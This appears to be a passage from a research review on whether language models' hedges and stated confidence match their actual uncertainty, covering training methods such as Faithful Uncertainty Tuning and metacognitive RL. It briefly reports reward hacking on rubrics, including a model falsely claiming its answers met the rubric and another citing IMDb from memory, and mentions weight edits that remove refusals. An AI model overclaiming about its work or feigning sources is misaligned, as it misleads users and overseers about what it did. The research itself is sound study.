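Stated doubt can also change without any visible change in decisions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) studied a Gemma 4 26B model whose weights another developer had edited to stop it refusing requests. The model had to predict whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall. The edited version gave 30% of its predictions a confidence of 60% or less, compared with 16% for the original, although its average confidence was less than one percentage point lower. Its written self-criticism contained fewer words of doubt than the original's, and it was about as likely as the original to make the same prediction on every attempt. The setting was narrow, with one prompt, a task close to a coin flip, and no option to decline.

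### Where performed hedging could come from

Models might copy the way people talk about confidence without learning when people are confident. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for this in models whose training data is public. For each answer and its stated probability, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the number given. They estimated each text's influence by comparing how training on it would change the model with the change that would make the model's response more likely.

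In OLMo2-13B, texts about the subject won these comparisons only 0.78 times as often as generic texts about confidence, which is direct evidence of imitation. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, they won 1.42 times as often, which is evidence against it. Even in OLMo2-13B, texts about the subject had the higher average influence. Xia and colleagues studied confidence stated as numbers, so it is plausible but not shown that models learn hedging phrases the same way. A model that draws on texts about the subject may still not be monitoring itself, since it could have learned from them that the subject is obscure.

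Human raters and automated judges can also reward an answer's tone, and the earlier evidence is that they discouraged hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that human raters marked down expressions of uncertainty, as did a reward model, a program that stands in for human raters during training. The reward model's average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones, and lower still for uncertain ones. Models trained on human feedback used more emphatic phrases than uncertain ones, while models without that training did the reverse. This is fairly direct evidence that rewards can change how sure a model sounds, though here they led models to express too little doubt.

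More recent judges seem to reward vagueness, a different kind of caution. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite answers to 100 questions, mostly about language technology, to make them vaguer. On average, four reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the resulting pairs, and they chose the vague version much more often than people did. It is plausible that such judges teach models to hedge, since a vague claim, like a hedged one, is hard to prove wrong. The experiment doesn't establish this, because an answer can be vague without expressing doubt, and the experiment tested the judges rather than a model trained on their scores.

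Fixed templates could come from rubrics, the checklists that some developers use to reward answers. A rubric item might require the response to advise seeing a healthcare provider, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a stock disclaimer satisfies this item without any real reasoning about safety. The survey draws on *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training raised the share of satisfied items that require something to be present from 27.6% to 42.5%. That figure covers all such items, so it doesn't show that disclaimers became more common.

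There is better evidence that rubrics can teach a model to make unfounded claims about its own work. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the requested derivation, and the judge could give those answers high scores. This is overclaiming rather than hedging, but the incentive is the same because the model is rewarded for the statement whether or not it is true.

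Models can also settle on a few expressions of confidence under reinforcement learning, and there is direct evidence of this for numbers. Wang and colleagues found that other reinforcement learning methods left Qwen3-8B with the same narrow range of confidence values as RLCR did. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that RLCR pushed stated confidence towards the extremes. For hedging phrases, collapse is only plausible, although the same mathematics would apply if each phrase stood for a fixed confidence value. If one phrase had 99% of the probability, the pushes on all the phrases could total at most 0.02, so training could hardly move the model away from it.

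### Matching accuracy or matching uncertainty

To test whether a hedge reflects a model's uncertainty, researchers measure faithful calibration, which compares the confidence the model expresses with its own uncertainty, usually estimated from how consistent its outputs are. Accuracy alone can't show this. Suppose a model is right on 30% of the questions in each of two groups. On recent prizes, it names last year's winner in every sample. On birthplaces, its answers vary, and the one it gives appears in only 30% of samples. Stating 30% confidence would match the model's accuracy in both groups, but it would reflect the model's uncertainty only on birthplaces.

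| Questions | Consistency | Accuracy | Calibrated confidence | Faithful confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent prizes | 100% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Birthplaces | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A model that states 30% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but it presents its answers about prizes as uncertain even though it would give the same ones every time. The faithful model states higher confidence in the answers it would repeat, and its calibration error is 0.35.

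Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, score a response by

F = 1 − average of |D − C|

For each claim in the response, D is how decisive the wording sounds, from 0 to 1, and C is the share of other sampled responses that don't contradict the claim. In the example, stating 30% throughout gives an average faithfulness, F, of 0.65. A model's score is calculated by grouping its responses by C, averaging F within each group, and then averaging the groups equally. The equal weighting keeps a model that always sounds certain from scoring well just because most of its answers are consistent. Such a model scores about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful one scores 1.

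Untrained models do badly on this kind of measure. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that without special instructions, they often sounded almost fully decisive even when very uncertain. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores by up to 0.2.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema and colleagues trained models to write hedges that match their consistency. If a model blames Elmo in about half of its answers to "Who pushed Big Bird?", it should say that Elmo possibly did it. The method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, works as follows:

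1. The model answers each training question ten times.
2. For each answer, the researchers calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. They translate that share into a phrase, using studies of how people interpret such phrases. For example, 40% to 55% becomes "possible" and 80% to 90% becomes "very likely".
4. Another model works the phrase into the answer, or a program adds a stock sentence such as "It is possible."
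5. The original model trains on the hedged answers.

No step uses the correct answer. The training set keeps all ten answers, right or wrong, so the model learns to describe its mix of answers rather than change it.

On PopQA, the faithfulness of OLMo2 13B rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while instructing the model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. Faithfulness reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two datasets not used in training. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Changing the set of hedges made little difference, so the method doesn't depend on particular words.

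When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the untrained model named Bruce Beresford without hedging. When told to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson "according to IMDb" and added that it couldn't confirm this with absolute certainty. It was answering from memory, so both the citation and the caution were feigned. After training, the model wrote that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director, and in other samples it named several other people with similar doubt.

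The new wording is faithful but can be odd to read. On PopQA, the trained model described 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". A user may think the model is denying the answer, but these words mean that it rarely gives the same answer twice.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first train a model to put a confidence number after each sentence, then have another model turn the numbers into hedges. They separate the steps partly because reinforcement learning might otherwise teach the model to reuse a few phrases, which the usual faithfulness score doesn't penalize.

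The target for each sentence is again its consistency with other sampled responses. The main reward is for numbers close to those targets, and other terms reward correct answers, calibration and format. The model also estimates how faithful its own numbers were. If F is the actual share of sentences with a number close enough to the target, and E is the model's estimate of that share, then

Z = 1 − (E − F)²

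The training algorithm is GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation. When a response's reward for faithfulness is above its group's average, the algorithm multiplies the excess by 1 + Z. Suppose two responses each exceed the average by 0.2 and have faithful numbers on 80% of their sentences. If the model estimated 80% for the first, Z is 1 and the excess becomes 0.4. If it estimated 30% for the second, Z is 0.75 and the excess becomes 0.35.

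The researchers trained small Llama and Qwen models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten datasets. They used a revised faithfulness score, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for OLMo2. "Plain RL" means RL without the multiplier.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
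| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Plain RL | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Metacognitive feedback, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| Metacognitive feedback, edited hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

With special prompting, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, though both are older than the best models of December 2026. The multiplier mainly helped Qwen with transfer. With plain RL, Qwen scored 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 on a hallucination test. With metacognitive feedback, it scored at least 0.82 on every dataset.

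It is less clear that accurate self-judgement caused the gain. Z is a lenient score. A model that always estimated 50% would get at least 0.75, so its multiplier would always be between 1.75 and 2. Faithful responses would then get most of the extra weight whether or not the model could judge their faithfulness. Plain RL lacks both the extra weight and the self-judgement, so comparing the two methods can't separate their effects. Liu and colleagues do report that the model's estimates of its own faithfulness improved during training.

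The choice of training questions mattered too. Before training, the model rated how well its hedges matched its confidence on each candidate question, and the researchers used the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. When they trained Qwen on randomly chosen questions instead, its faithfulness was 0.76 rather than 0.83, but its accuracy was 23%, compared with 55% for the untrained model. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't guarantee useful answers.

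### Consistency as a stand-in for uncertainty

Both methods treat output consistency as the model's uncertainty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied several estimates of confidence to the same written reasoning and got different results for how faithful that reasoning was. A model may therefore not have a single level of uncertainty that its words could match.

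Small samples add noise. If other responses agree with an answer half the time, an estimate of that rate from nine responses will typically be off by about 17 percentage points, which is more than the width of most of the bands that Eikema and colleagues assign to phrases. Averaging over many questions during training reduces this noise, but it can't add information that consistency doesn't contain.

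Gemma 3 rejected some of its own wrong answers for reasons that its answer probabilities didn't reflect. Such a model might repeat an answer every time and still have grounds to doubt it. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would teach it to express certainty in that answer. In metacognitive feedback, the calibration reward favors expressing the doubt, but the faithfulness reward penalizes it.

Stated confidence isn't a stable standard either. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask again about the same fixed answers, confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. Consistency is still a reasonable target because anyone can measure it without knowing the right answer, but a high faithfulness score shows agreement only with measured consistency, not with everything the model could detect.

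### Doubt added by an editor

A hedge can reflect a model's uncertainty even when a second model adds it afterwards. In the metacognitive feedback method, the editor is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which has no access to the first model's activations. It receives the finished answer, suitable hedges for each sentence's confidence number, and notes on style and audience. If the first model had been less sure, the number would have been lower and the editor would have chosen a more doubtful phrase, so the hedge depends on the first model's uncertainty about that answer. Editing also hardly changed the faithfulness scores.

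Stock phrases can be faithful to a model's uncertainty. When OLMo2 13B learned to end its answers with sentences such as "It is possible", its faithfulness on PopQA was 0.73, not far below the 0.78 it reached with hedges worked into the text. Varied or repetitive wording is therefore poor evidence of whether hedges reflect uncertainty. A better test is to change how sure the model is, for example by giving it a document that contains the answer, and see whether the hedge changes too.

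However, an editor works on an answer that is already complete, so it can't help the model act on its doubt. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) argues that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and metacognitive feedback both train a model to express how consistent its answers are, while leaving the answers themselves largely unchanged. A user can look up a claim that the model calls doubtful. But the main results for both methods cover only how faithful the expressed confidence was and how often the answers were right. A model could do well on both without ever declining a question or checking its work.
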